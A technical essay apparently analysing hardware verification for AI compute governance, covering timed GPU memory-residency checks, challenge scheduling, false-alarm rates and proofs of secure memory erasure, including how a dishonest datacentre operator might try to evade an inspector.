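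Monfared and colleagues mix challenge data into every block of the hash, also to guard against precomputation. They call this Argon2id's keyed mode, but it must differ from the standard one. In the specification, the secret key can be at most about 4.3 GB long and enters the computation once, at the start. Proofs about standard Argon2id therefore do not automatically apply to their custom version.

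### The H100 experiment

The main experiment consisted of 550 timed measurements with 60 GB of challenge data. The data was in the H100's own memory in the "hot" case and in pinned host memory in the "cold" case. The operating system cannot move pinned memory to disk, and the GPU can read it directly over PCIe. The response times formed two groups more than 350 milliseconds apart, and the researchers describe the two cases as trivial to distinguish. That seems fair for these two cases, because a round trip within a datacentre takes well under a millisecond, so ordinary network variation would rarely hide such a gap.

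The size of the gap is harder to explain. Monfared and colleagues estimate it as the size of the data divided by the bandwidth of the link:

gap ≈ S / B

With S = 60 GB and a peak one-way PCIe rate of B = 64 GB/s, the transfer would take 0.94 seconds. Subtracting the 0.02 seconds the GPU would need to read the data from its own memory leaves a delay of 0.92 seconds, more than two and a half times the reported 350 milliseconds. Moving all 60 GB with a delay of only 350 milliseconds would require a link speed of more than 160 GB/s. Scattered reads usually run below the peak rate, which widens the gap.

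The typical gap may have been close to a second, with 350 milliseconds being only the distance between the nearest edges of the two groups. This would be consistent with the researchers' statement that the gap "exceeds" 350 milliseconds. Alternatively, a challenge may read only part of the data. At the peak PCIe rate, a 350-millisecond delay corresponds to about 23 GB. If every copy of Argon2id read as much challenge data as it had working memory, and the copies together filled the remaining 20 GB of the H100, the delay would be about 0.3 seconds. This fits the measurement, but it is a guess. Monfared and colleagues give neither the number of copies nor the speed of the link, and they don't compare their estimate with the measurement.

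The answer affects what the inspector can detect. Suppose the company moves only 6 GB, a tenth of the data, and the delay shrinks in proportion. The reply would arrive about 92 milliseconds late if the challenge reads everything, but only about 35 milliseconds late if the full gap is 350 milliseconds. Moving 6 GB would free enough memory for a 3-billion-weight model at 16 bits. The experiment compared all of the data in one place with all of it in the other, so it provides no direct evidence about moving smaller amounts.

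Monfared and colleagues also ran the check remotely and with "pre-touched" data. They do not define pre-touching, but it normally means reading through a block beforehand so that the processor has its addresses ready. Pre-touching made the replies faster, but resident and non-resident data were still clearly distinguishable. This is mildly reassuring, because an operator could pre-touch data to reduce the delay. Monfared and colleagues do not say how far away the remote machine was, which matters to an inspector in another city.

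### Running the check beside a language model

A residency check is of little use if the GPU cannot do its declared work while the check runs. Monfared and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with language models of several sizes running on the H100. The smaller models left the challenge data in place, but Qwen2.5-72B displaced part of it.

The check leaves only 20 GB for the approved model. That is enough for at most 10 billion weights at 16 bits, and fewer once users' conversations take up space. Qwen2.5-72B would need 144 GB at 16 bits and 36 GB even at 4 bits, so an inspector who had approved it could not fairly ask the company to hold her data on the same H100.

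The researchers do not explain how the data spilled over. Memory that a program reserves with CUDA's ordinary allocation command normally stays on the GPU, and a second program that tries to reserve too much gets an error. Data moves to host memory only if the program used a different kind of allocation that allows automatic moves, or if someone moves it. With ordinary allocation, an honest company would find that its model failed to load, and would probably notice and call the inspector. An automatic spill could make the company fail a check without knowing why.

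The overhead measurements covered ten minutes with a language model running. The check had a negligible effect on power use and throughput (tokens produced per second). The same researchers' compute puzzles, which run continuously, raised power use noticeably. Much of the difference comes from the schedule. With waits averaging one minute, the GPU answered about ten challenges in the ten minutes, so even if each had taken a full second, they would have occupied it for less than 2 percent of the time. A ten-minute average could still hide a brief pause for users whenever a challenge arrived.

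The researchers acknowledge that memory is the main resource the check uses up. They also write that an operator who keeps the challenge data in place will significantly reduce the model's throughput, which they regard as a deterrent to hiding intensive work. However, they measured a negligible loss of throughput. Both can be true if the model they measured fitted easily in the remaining memory and the deterrent applies to models that don't. An honest company would lose the same 60 GB as a dishonest one, memory it could otherwise have used for a larger model or more simultaneous conversations. A test that keeps the workload fixed would miss that loss.

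The check is therefore easiest to justify on GPUs that the company has declared idle or that serve only small models, because an honest operator loses little there by giving up the 60 GB.

### When to send the challenges

The company can use the memory for other work between challenges and restore the data before the next one, so the inspector's schedule matters as much as the hash function. Monfared and colleagues draw each waiting time uniformly between 0 and 120 seconds. They argue that this avoids long gaps that an adversary could exploit, and find no practical advantage in alternatives such as exponential waits.

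With exponential waits, the chance of a challenge in the next second does not depend on how long ago the last one came. With uniform waits, that chance is only 1 in 120 immediately after a challenge and rises as the two-minute limit approaches. If the company removes the data for d seconds, starting a seconds after the last challenge, the inspector catches it with probability d/(120 − a), up to a maximum of 1. With exponential waits that have the same 60-second average, the probability is 1 − e^(−d/60) for any value of a. The table compares the two for an absence of 30 seconds.

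| When the 30-second absence begins | Caught with uniform waits | Caught with exponential waits |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a challenge | 25% | 39% |
| 45 seconds after the last challenge | 40% | 39% |
| 90 seconds after the last challenge | 100% | 39% |
| At a moment unrelated to the challenges | 44% | 39% |

Uniform waits do slightly better against a company that ignores the challenges, for instance one whose software occasionally displaces the data by accident. But the company knows when each challenge arrives, so a dishonest one would remove the data immediately after answering, when a uniform schedule is weakest.

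The difference is larger over many rounds. Suppose the company removes the data for d seconds after every challenge. With uniform waits, it gets an average of 120 − d/2 seconds of illicit use before the inspector catches it, which is 105 seconds for 30-second absences and nearly 120 for very short ones. With exponential waits, the average is 60 seconds, whatever the length of the absences. To match this against short absences, an inspector with uniform waits would have to send twice as many challenges. Uniform timing is therefore worse against the operator who matters most, although either schedule would catch a persistent offender quickly. A company that removed the data for 30 seconds after every challenge would go uncaught for ten rounds 5.6 percent of the time with uniform waits and 0.7 percent with exponential ones.

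*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998), which covers internet measurement, explains that when samples are separated by random waits, only exponentially distributed waits make their timing impossible to predict. It adds that a uniform distribution can be useful for limiting the longest gap, but that the next sample becomes highly predictable as the limit approaches. With exponential waits averaging 60 seconds, 13.5 percent of gaps last more than two minutes, but the company cannot tell in advance which ones will, so it cannot safely exploit them.

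More frequent challenges would leave less time to cheat, but they quickly become impractical on small devices. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) gives an example in which a processor would have to spend almost 80 percent of its time on checks to catch all malware that comes and goes between them. A GPU might do better, because the company needs almost a second to copy 60 GB back over PCIe, while the GPU can read the same data from its own memory in about 18 milliseconds. If a challenge took little longer than that, one per second would use a few percent of the GPU's time and leave the company almost no chance to use the full 60 GB for something else. The company could still use a single gigabyte between challenges and restore it in 16 milliseconds.

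A device could also check itself and store the results for later. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) proposes this for unattended devices and suggests that checking at irregular intervals might help against malware that moves in and out. The design relies on a secret key and a clock that the malware cannot tamper with. An untrusted GPU server has nowhere safe to keep either, except perhaps a trusted execution environment on the host. This environment could issue challenges at random times even when the inspector was offline, and network delays would not affect its measurements.

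### What the experiments leave untested

Monfared and colleagues used only host memory as the outside location and, apart from the pre-touch runs, report no attempt to speed up a dishonest answer. An operator might, for example, keep the most useful part of the data on the GPU or copy data back while the GPU is already hashing.

The amount of challenge data also has to scale with the GPU's memory. On an H200 with 141 GB, the same 60 GB would leave 81 GB free, about as much as an entire H100 has. Covering three-quarters of the memory, as in the experiment, would take about 106 GB.

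The researchers set no time limit for a passing answer and report no rates of false alarms or missed violations, though they say users could estimate these rates for their own deployments. When the data is all in GPU memory or all in host memory, almost any limit between the two groups of response times would probably work. If the company moves only part of the data, or moves it somewhere faster than host memory, the groups may overlap, and the inspector would need those rates to choose a limit.

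## Setting the time limit and counting false alarms

If the time limit is too tight, an honest company will sometimes miss it, which is a false alarm. If it is too loose, a company that has moved the data can still meet it, which is a missed violation. To estimate how often either error happens, the inspector first has to time many honest replies and see how much they vary.

Suppose honest replies take μ seconds on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of σ. A common rule sets the limit at

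T = μ + zσ

where a larger z means fewer false alarms. If the times follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, z = 2.5 gives about six false alarms per thousand checks, and z = 4.75 gives about one per million.

The difference between T and μ is slack that a dishonest company can use. If a challenge reads every byte once, and data stored elsewhere comes back over a link with bandwidth B, the company can store roughly slack × B of data elsewhere without missing the limit. On an H100 with a 64 GB/s PCIe link, that is about 0.6 GB for 10 milliseconds of slack and about 6 GB for 100 milliseconds.

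The inspector should time the honest replies on a GPU that she controls. If she calibrates on the company's GPU instead, the company can slow its replies by 50 milliseconds and gain the same amount of slack in every later check. Corrections for network delay carry the same risk. Monfared and colleagues' procedure for continuous compute puzzles subtracts a latency offset from each response time. If the inspector estimated that offset from test messages echoed by the company's server, the company could inflate the offset by delaying the echoes.

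### What the clock can tell apart

Whether two memory locations belong to the same response-time domain depends on the memory, the clock and the clock's position. Cankaya puts a small read at 70 to 200 nanoseconds from a server's own memory, 1 to 2 microseconds from another server's memory and 3 to 6 microseconds from a fast solid-state drive. The drive figure is for a model that Intel advertised as the fastest for datacentres, so most drives will be slower.

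Cankaya expects timing noise of tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds at the server's network port, assuming the software accesses the network card directly. Going through the operating system adds much more variation. With direct access, the extra time for a remote read would be about ten times the noise.

| Position of the clock | What limits it | What it could probably distinguish |
|---|---|---|
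| On the GPU | The operator controls the GPU | Near and far parts of the GPU's own memory |
| Inside the server, beside the GPU | PCIe delay of about 500 ns, plus its variation | Local memory from another server's memory |
| At the server's network port | Noise of tens to low hundreds of ns on a tuned path | Local memory from another server's memory |
| Several switches away | Queues in the switches | Slow disks; large blocks of moved data |
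| In another city | Round trips of milliseconds, with variation | Large blocks of moved data |

The most precise measurements come from the GPU's own clock. Alpay and Alpay found a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds between reads within one half of a B200 and reads across its two halves. On an RTX 5090, their readings typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. Such measurements may be good enough for a customer who suspects a reseller of swapping GPUs, but an inspector who thinks the company has altered the firmware cannot rely on a clock inside the same chip.

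The network port is a reasonable compromise because the inspector can attach her own device there without opening the server. But no one had demonstrated telling one server's memory from another's this way when Cankaya wrote, and Cankaya lists the necessary measurements, from a PCIe slot, the network port and behind several switches, as open research. Cost also matters, because coarse timing might need only a small change to the network monitors Cankaya already proposes, while the finest resolution could require one probe per server.

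### Latency tests and bandwidth tests

A latency test asks for small pieces of data one at a time, each giving the location of the next. A bandwidth test asks for so much data that the speed of the link determines the response time. The residency check on the H100 is mainly a bandwidth test. Monfared and colleagues describe each read as dependent on the last, but the GPU runs thousands of these chains of reads at once and works on others while one waits for memory.

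*SAGE*, the timed checksum for GPU programs, deliberately hides memory latency. A read from the A100's memory takes about 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the checksum does enough arithmetic in the meantime that the wait adds no time. A test meant to expose latency must instead leave the GPU with nothing else to do during the wait. Its data must also be much larger than the cache. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) cautions that a test using well under half the capacity of the shared cache never reaches GPU memory. On an H100, half of that cache is about 25 MB.

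A chain of reads can make a small delay add up to a detectable one. If fetching one piece from another server adds a microsecond, fetching a thousand in sequence adds a millisecond. The company can avoid most of this delay by forwarding the entire question to the other server, which follows the chain in its own memory and sends back the answer. This adds only one round trip, however long the chain is.

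*Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms* (Jakobsson and Johansson, 2010) addresses this by having the verifier send new random seeds while the computation is running, so a cheating device has to forward every seed to its helper. After k seeds, the added delay is k round trips, but independent noise grows only with the square root of k. Suppose each forwarding adds 1.5 microseconds, and ordinary networking software produces 5 microseconds of noise per exchange. The delay from one seed would be too small to distinguish from the noise, but 400 seeds would add 600 microseconds of delay against about 100 microseconds of noise.

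That calculation requires a clock at the declared server's own port. If the company's switches lie between the clock and the server, they can send the seeds straight to the other machine, leaving no detour to measure. The inspector must also know the honest time per exchange to well within 1.5 microseconds, because an error in that baseline accumulates with each exchange, just as the delay does.

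### Faster links leave a smaller gap

For a bandwidth test, the expected delay from moving S gigabytes is

delay = S × (1/B_far − 1/B_near)

where B_near is the bandwidth of GPU memory and B_far is that of the link to the other location. Newer machines have much faster links than the H100's PCIe connection. NVIDIA's GH200 joins a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU through a connection called NVLink-C2C, which carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction.

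Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues measured transfers in a Swiss supercomputer whose nodes each contain four GH200s (*Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*, 2024). Copies from the CPU's memory to the GPU's ran at 416 GB/s. *Pie* (2024), which describes a system for serving language models partly from CPU memory, reports 419 GB/s. The GPU reads its own memory at 3.6 TB/s, according to *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025). The next table applies the formula to 60 GB of challenge data. Its last column shows how much data a company could move if the limit allowed 10 milliseconds of slack.

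| Where the data went | Bandwidth | Delay for 60 GB | Hidden by 10 ms of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100: host memory over PCIe (peak rate) | 64 GB/s | 0.92 s | 0.65 GB |
| H100: neighbouring GPU over NVLink (peak rate) | 450 GB/s | 0.12 s | 5.2 GB |
| GH200: its own CPU's memory (measured) | 416 GB/s | 0.13 s | 4.7 GB |
| GH200: neighbouring GPU in a four-way node (measured) | 132 GB/s | 0.44 s | 1.4 GB |
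| GH200: neighbour's CPU memory (measured) | 88 GB/s | 0.66 s | 0.9 GB |

The delay for CPU memory is about seven times shorter on the GH200 than on the H100. If the 350-millisecond gap that Monfared and colleagues measured on the H100 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 50 milliseconds. On the H100 server, a neighbouring GPU's memory is quicker to reach than the CPU's, but in the four-way GH200 node it is slower, because each GPU divides its NVLink connections among three neighbours. An inspector therefore needs a separate time limit for each server design, even when the GPUs belong to the same generation.

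The GB200 combines a Grace CPU with two GPUs of the later Blackwell generation. Khalilov and colleagues put the maximum bandwidth of Grace's memory at 500 GB/s, so moving 60 GB from there to one of the GPUs would take at least 0.12 seconds, however fast the link. A neighbouring GPU could send the same data in about 0.07 seconds, since NVIDIA rates this generation of NVLink at 900 GB/s each way.

These delays assume that the GPU fetches the moved data only after it has finished with the rest, but a clever operator would do both at once. Reading 60 GB from a GH200's own memory takes about 17 milliseconds, during which the CPU link can deliver 7 GB. The operator could therefore keep 7 GB elsewhere and still finish on time if the test let it choose the order of its reads. If the hashing takes longer than the reading, it could move even more. Randomly scattered reads give some protection, since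 *Pie* reports that only transfers above 16 MB reached 95 percent of the link's bandwidth. But *Pie* adds that GPUs can hide much of the slowdown from small reads. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024) explains that the GH200's GPU also fetches small pieces of CPU memory directly, without the page faults (interruptions to move a whole block of memory) that earlier systems relied on.

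### How earlier designers separated honest and dishonest times

Jakobsson and Johansson designed memory-printing to detect malware on mobile phones. It fills all the phone's free memory with pseudorandom data in a scattered order, then computes a keyed hash of the contents. Malware that stays in memory has to store the displaced data elsewhere, usually in flash. On the Android phone they used as an example, a read took 20 nanoseconds from ordinary memory and about 1 microsecond from flash, or about 50 times as long.

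The mobile network was a much larger source of uncertainty, with a typical one-way delay of 80 milliseconds. Jakobsson and Johansson proposed using the phone's SIM card as the clock. The card would count in a loop between messages from the phone, then send the authenticated counts to the verifier. This removes nearly all the network variation from the timing. A GPU server could use a small tamper-resistant device beside the GPU in the same way, but the device would need to withstand attacks by the server's owner as well as by malware.

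*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) makes small delays visible by accumulating them. The test device, a single-board computer, evaluates a random polynomial over 192 KB of fast on-chip memory, visiting the contents in a scrambled order, while a separate microcontroller times it over a serial cable. Malware that occupies even one word of the tested memory has to swap the original contents back in on every pass, adding a small delay each time. The underlying theory, from *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019), gives minimum time and memory requirements for the calculation in a detailed model of a computer.

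An honest run of 500 passes took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Swapping one word to the board's main memory on each pass added about 4 milliseconds, and swapping it to a faster region used for input and output added about 1 millisecond. The smaller delay is 2 microseconds per pass, roughly the size of the jitter in the serial link, so a single pass could not have reliably detected it.

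Raising the time limit reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If run times are normally distributed, allowing one false alarm per million runs requires a limit 4.75 standard deviations above the average, or 0.88 milliseconds. The slower attack still exceeds this limit easily. The faster attack exceeds it by only 0.12 milliseconds on average, and because its times vary by about 0.13 milliseconds, roughly one attempt in six would go undetected. Doubling the number of passes would double the delay an attack causes but increase the noise by only 41 percent, if the noise is independent from pass to pass.

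Doku and Dinda report no missed attacks and, for most of their tests, no false alarms. But they ran each scenario only 50 times, and zero errors in 50 runs is consistent with a true error rate of almost 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. One of their rules is designed to flag the most extreme 5 percent of honest runs, or two or three out of 50, so the reported false alarm rate of zero is puzzling.

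*SAGE* does the timing inside the GPU server. A program in a trusted execution environment on the CPU sends a challenge to an A100 and times the checksum. The checksum uses every multiprocessor and as many registers as possible, so any other work on the GPU should slow it down. An honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The limit was 2.5 standard deviations above the average (z = 2.5), or 0.4964 seconds. With one useless instruction added to the checksum's loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

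*SAGE* calls the redirection of reads to a correct copy a substitution attack. A memory-copy attack, in which the attacker runs an altered program in one place while the checksum reads an untouched copy in another, is harder to stop. *SAGE* counters it with code that rewrites one of its own instructions according to the current checksum, so the attacker has to make each change in both copies. But the A100 reloads a rewritten instruction only after other code has pushed the old one out of its cache, so the loop had to become much larger, and the GPU's utilization fell from 99 to 75 percent. The tight limit of 0.4964 seconds comes from the version without this defence. A fourth version had the defence and full utilization, but calculating the expected answer took 497 seconds on one main processor and 2,337 on another.

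A proxy attack forwards the challenge to another GPU. *SAGE* handles faster GPUs in the same server by checking the most powerful one first and keeping it busy while checking the others. For GPUs elsewhere, it relies on network delay and suggests shortening the checksum until the slack in the time limit is smaller than that delay. The slack in the published experiment was 2.3 milliseconds, over a thousand times the 1 to 2 microseconds Cankaya gives for a remote read, so an identical A100 in the next server could have answered in time. A GPU 1 percent faster would gain another 5 milliseconds. A residency check has the same weakness, so a time limit cannot replace a test of which GPU is answering.

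The phone and single-board designs also depend on a cooperative owner. A phone's owner wants to find the malware, and Doku and Dinda's verifier has physical possession of the device and can switch off anything that disturbs the timing. The inspector has neither advantage, and she tests the company's GPU while it is serving users.

### False alarms on ten thousand GPUs

Checking each of 10,000 GPUs once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. *SAGE*'s false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent would produce about 72,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of one in a million would still produce about 14. Someone might have to investigate each one.

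Showing that the rate is one in a million takes far more data than any of these experiments collected. The inspector would need about 3 million checks on honest GPUs, with no failures, to support it at 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand GPUs could supply them in five hours, but only if she already knew they were all honest. With 100 GPUs of her own, it would take about three weeks.

She should not fit a normal distribution to a few hundred measurements and extrapolate from it, because rare delays usually have different causes from common ones. For example, if a reply sent over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, is lost in the network, Linux normally waits at least 200 milliseconds before sending it again. That is longer than the entire expected delay for data in a GH200's CPU memory. A sample of a thousand replies might include no lost packets, but 14.4 million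 replies a day almost certainly would include some.

The way alarms are distributed across GPUs can help the inspector tell dishonest machines from honest ones. Suppose that one of the 10,000 GPUs is missing its data 1 percent of the time, and that every check during those periods fails. That GPU produces about 14 real alarms a day, as many as all the honest GPUs together produce by accident, but its alarms all come from one machine instead of being scattered across thousands. If the inspector investigates only GPUs with at least two alarms in a day, she will almost certainly find the dishonest one. If accidental errors are independent, she will investigate an honest one only about once every three months.

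### When repeating a failed check helps

Repeating a failed check can reduce false alarms. If errors are independent and occur once in a million checks, two in a row happen once in a trillion. Among 10,000 GPUs, that would be one false alarm every 190 years. *SAGE* restarts its verification after a failure for this reason.

An immediate retry can also let a dishonest company escape a residency check. A company that knows it answered late can restore the data within a second and pass the retry. If that pass cancels the failure, the company can keep removing the data and restore it only when challenged. The inspector should therefore keep the first failure on record and send extra challenges at random times over the following hours. An immediate retry is still useful for finding out whether a fault persists.

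Accidental failures on the same GPU are often related. Doku and Dinda attribute a shifting baseline to changes in processor frequency, overheating and background activity, and say that a scan during or just after overheating can be tens of milliseconds slower. A GPU that fails because it is too hot will probably fail again a few seconds later. If half of all accidental failures have a cause that lasts until the retry, the 14 daily false alarms fall only to seven. Doku and Dinda found no correlation between successive runs, but they had disabled interrupts and used a single processor core. An inspector would have to measure how often a check on a busy GPU fails when the previous one failed.

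Failures can also spread across machines. A congested switch may delay replies from every GPU behind it, producing hundreds of alarms in a minute and none for the rest of the month. Counting these alarms separately would exaggerate the evidence against the company, so the inspector should treat them as one event. But she should not excuse them automatically, because a company that controls the switch can cause the congestion.

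Repeated checks can also reveal a removal too small for a single check to catch. If the company keeps 0.1 GB in host memory, each reply from an H100 arrives about 1.5 milliseconds late. If reply times have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, that delay is hard to see in one reply, but the average of 100 replies has a standard deviation of only 0.5 milliseconds, a third of the delay. Averaging cannot remove a change that affects all 100 replies, such as a rise in the datacentre's temperature. To account for such changes, the inspector could compare the GPU with others of the same model in the same room, but this fails if the company has moved the same amount of data from all of them.

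## Filling the memory so that nothing else fits

A residency check can show that 60 GB of challenge data is in an H100's memory. It doesn't cover the remaining 20 GB, the server's 2 TB of host memory or its disks, any of which could hold a hidden model. To rule that out, the inspector has to fill all of this space with data she knows and then check that the data is there. She also has to know the machine's true capacity, because a company that had secretly installed extra memory could pass the check and still have room for a hidden model.

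Cryptographers call such a protocol a proof of secure erasure. It only has to show that the memory is full of the verifier's data at the time of the test. Unlike the wiping a company does before selling old drives, it doesn't have to defeat forensic recovery.

### How a proof of secure erasure works

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device returns a keyed hash of it. The last bits to arrive are the key, so the device can't start hashing until it has received all the data. The protocol fails if malware on the device can pass the data to an accomplice, so the verifier has to isolate the device, for instance by jamming its radio or putting it in a Faraday cage.

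*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-phase protocol that replaces isolation with the weaker condition that any accomplice is too far away to answer in time.

1. The device fills its memory with data that the verifier has sent or specified.
2. The verifier asks for the block at a random location, times the answer, and repeats this for many rounds.
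3. The verifier accepts only if every answer was correct and on time.

An honest device only has to look up each block, so the time limit can be short. The number of rounds depends on how much memory the verifier is willing to leave unproven. A cheater who keeps a fraction f of the memory for something else passes r rounds with a probability of about (1 − f)ʳ. A cheater hiding 6 KB in a 100 KB device therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of passing 112 rounds. Catching 1 GB hidden on an 80 GB H100 with the same confidence takes about 550 rounds, or roughly half a second at a millisecond each.

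Gil-Pons and colleagues ran 71 rounds in their tests, enough to guarantee that 90 percent of the memory was erased. Guaranteeing 99 percent would have taken hundreds of rounds, which they considered inefficient. Their devices communicated over Bluetooth, so each round was slow. In a datacentre, the extra rounds would add almost no time.

### Sending the data or generating it

The verifier can stream random data to the machine, or send a short seed from which the machine generates the data itself. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. According to samdorey, the company chose the seed method for GPU servers because streaming 500 TB to a full rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link.

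But most of that 500 TB must be disk space, and Amodo's tests suggest that disks are slower than the link. Streaming looks much better for volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The DGX H100 server has 2.64 TB of GPU and host memory combined, which one 400-gigabit network card could fill in about 53 seconds. The inspector would need a source beside the server that can supply random data at that rate, because the same transfer would take almost six hours over a one-gigabit connection from her office.

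The microcontroller tests by Gil-Pons and colleagues also show how much the connection matters. On a chip with its own Bluetooth module, protocols that sent all the data took over 23 seconds to erase 8 KB, while the fastest protocol that generated the data instead took 1.3 seconds. On two slower chips with a simpler radio, sending 2 KB took under three seconds, which was faster than every protocol that generated the data.

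Streaming also has the stronger proof. Bursuc and colleagues show that it works against a cheater with unlimited computing power, because nobody can recompute random data they have thrown away. Generated data is safe only if recomputing it takes longer than the time limit.

### Labels that are hard to recompute

The generating protocol uses a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to their starting point. The seed determines a hash function H, and the machine gives each point v a label:

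L(v) = H(v, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here p₁ to pₖ are the points with arrows into v. The machine has to compute their labels first, and it stores some of the labels in the memory under test.

The choice of graph matters because in a simple chain, where each label depends only on the previous one, the company could keep every hundredth label and free 99 percent of the memory. Rebuilding any missing label would take at most 99 hashes, or about 2.4 microseconds on Amodo's processor.

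Bursuc and colleagues therefore use a depth-robust graph, which still contains long paths after someone removes many of its points. Suppose an honest machine stores m labels and a cheater keeps only s, chosen from anywhere in the graph. At least m − s of the required labels then lie at the end of a path of at least γ labels that the cheater doesn't have. Each hash depends on the one before, so the cheater must compute the path in order, and extra processor cores don't help. If it can compute only q < γ hashes before the time limit, it can't rebuild any of those m − s labels.

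Most of the labels in such a graph are temporary. The machine computes them only to make the stored labels hard to rebuild, then overwrites them. Storing 2ᵏ labels takes (k² + k + 3) × 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 hashes. The machine can compute these almost entirely within the memory it is filling, which matters because any separate working space would not be wiped.

Graphs that take less computation may be possible. *A New Connection Between Node and Edge Depth Robust Graphs* (2019) describes one for a related purpose that takes work proportional to N log N for N labels, compared with N(log N)² here. But it may not be a direct substitute, because secure erasure requires that many long paths survive and that the labels can be computed in place.

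The security proof is also looser than the description above suggests. It is nearly exact for a cheater who never guesses when computing or answering. For other cheaters, the proof treats each stored label of w bits as holding only w − log₂ m − log₂ q bits. With the figures in Amodo's example below, that is about 209 bits out of 256, so the proof can't exclude a cheater who keeps up to 18 percent of the memory free. The gap for streamed data is about 0.4 percent. There is no sign that a real attack could exploit the larger gap. Using 64-byte labels instead of 32-byte ones would halve it, but Bursuc and colleagues say that closing it needs more work.

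### Amodo's numbers

In Amodo's example, 4.4 billion stored labels of 32 bytes each fill 130 GiB. In a single graph, the scaffolding raises the total number of labels to compute to 9.1 trillion, or 2,084 for each one stored. At the 40.9 million hashes per second Amodo measured, computing them all takes nearly 62 hours (samdorey rounds this down to 61).

One huge graph is far more secure than necessary. Amodo assumes that an answer may take up to 1 millisecond, in which a cheater could compute 40,900 hashes. The design requires γ to be a power of two, so the smallest safe value is 65,536. Each graph of that size fills only 2 MiB, so the machine can divide its memory into 66,560 of them.

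The next table applies the formula from Bursuc and colleagues to Amodo's hash rate of 40.9 million hashes per second. The times are for filling 130 GiB, except in the last row, where a single graph fills 128 GiB.

| Stored labels per graph (equal to γ) | Hashes per stored label | Time | Safe against 40,900 hashes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46 | 1.4 hours | No |
| 65,536 | 550 | 16 hours | Yes |
| 131,072 | 618 | 18 hours | Yes |
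| 4.3 billion | 2,118 | 62 hours | Yes |

Smaller graphs therefore cut the work by a factor of about four. Most of the remaining saving comes from computing many graphs at once. If the measured rate is for one core, 32 cores would reduce 16 hours to about half an hour.

Amodo ran its tests on H200 hardware and scaled the results to a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in NVIDIA's GB200 racks. It estimates that filling all the tray's volatile memory would take 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes). The CPU fills host memory using a function based on AES encryption, for which it has special instructions, while the GPU fills its own memory using the BLAKE3 hash. Each processor is relatively slow at the other's function, so neither would help much in rebuilding the other's labels.

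These are corrected figures. Amodo's first results left out part of the requirement that only hard-to-recompute labels count, and this affected the calculated wipe times. Counting easy-to-recompute labels makes a wipe look faster, but a cheater can discard those labels and rebuild them when asked.

The safety margin still looks thin. A processor 60 percent faster at this hash than Amodo's could rebuild a missing label in time, and a state could probably build a chip that did much better. Doubling γ to 131,072 would widen the margin and add only 12 percent to the work.

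Small graphs also help the verifier, who has to know the correct labels. For each label, she computes the 36 million hashes in its graph, which takes about 0.9 seconds on one core. She can compute the labels for 550 challenges in about eight minutes, while the company's machine is filling its memory. With a single huge graph, she might have to repeat most of the 62-hour computation.

### Why everything has to be full at once

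A 1-millisecond limit stops a cheater from recomputing labels but not from fetching them. The accomplice in the original protocol was far away, but here the company could keep the labels on another server in the same rack, or on its own disks. Reading from another server's memory or a fast solid-state drive takes only a few microseconds, so the company could answer hundreds of times faster than the limit requires.

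Cankaya concludes that the verifier must rule out remote memory by measuring the delay or physically disconnecting the machine. If neither is practical, the verifier can instead simultaneously fill every device the machine can reach, leaving nowhere to store the missing labels. If the verifier wiped one disk after another, the company could copy its data from the second to the first between tests.

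Amodo's 43-minute figure doesn't include the disks, so that time is enough only if someone has unplugged them. Otherwise, the disks could hold both the hidden data and a copy of the labels.

Filling the disks as well takes much longer. Amodo filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB/s, because such drives write quickly only to a small part of their storage. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel would shorten this time, and newer drives should sustain higher speeds, but Amodo had not yet tested either.

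Solid-state drives also contain spare flash memory that ordinary write commands can't reach. If a 3.84 TB drive has 7 percent spare, altered firmware could hide about 270 GB there, enough for the 16-bit weights of a model with 130 billion weights. Cankaya lists evasion through this spare capacity as an open question. This risk is a good reason to build AI servers without local disks, or to remove the disks before a wipe.

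Network switches have storage too. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches describes how to wipe the internal drive, which leaves the switch without an operating system until a technician restores it through a serial console. The procedure suits an owner disposing of equipment, but it doesn't prove to an inspector who distrusts that owner that the drive was wiped.

Any wipe has to spare the memory that holds the wiping program. An operating system normally gives programs virtual addresses and may move their data to disk without notifying them. To prevent this, Amodo had to run the wiping code inside the operating system, where a mistake could crash the machine by overwriting something it needed. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, a stripped-down version wiped more than 1,900 MB of 2 GB.

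For larger systems, samdorey expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, although fitting the GPU drivers into so little space needs further work. One gibibyte is too small for a large language model, but a thousand systems with 1 GiB each would have about 1.07 TB in total, enough for the full training state of a model with 67 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight. The company would still have to spread the data across the systems and collect it again without anyone noticing the traffic.

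### Computing with memory that is already full

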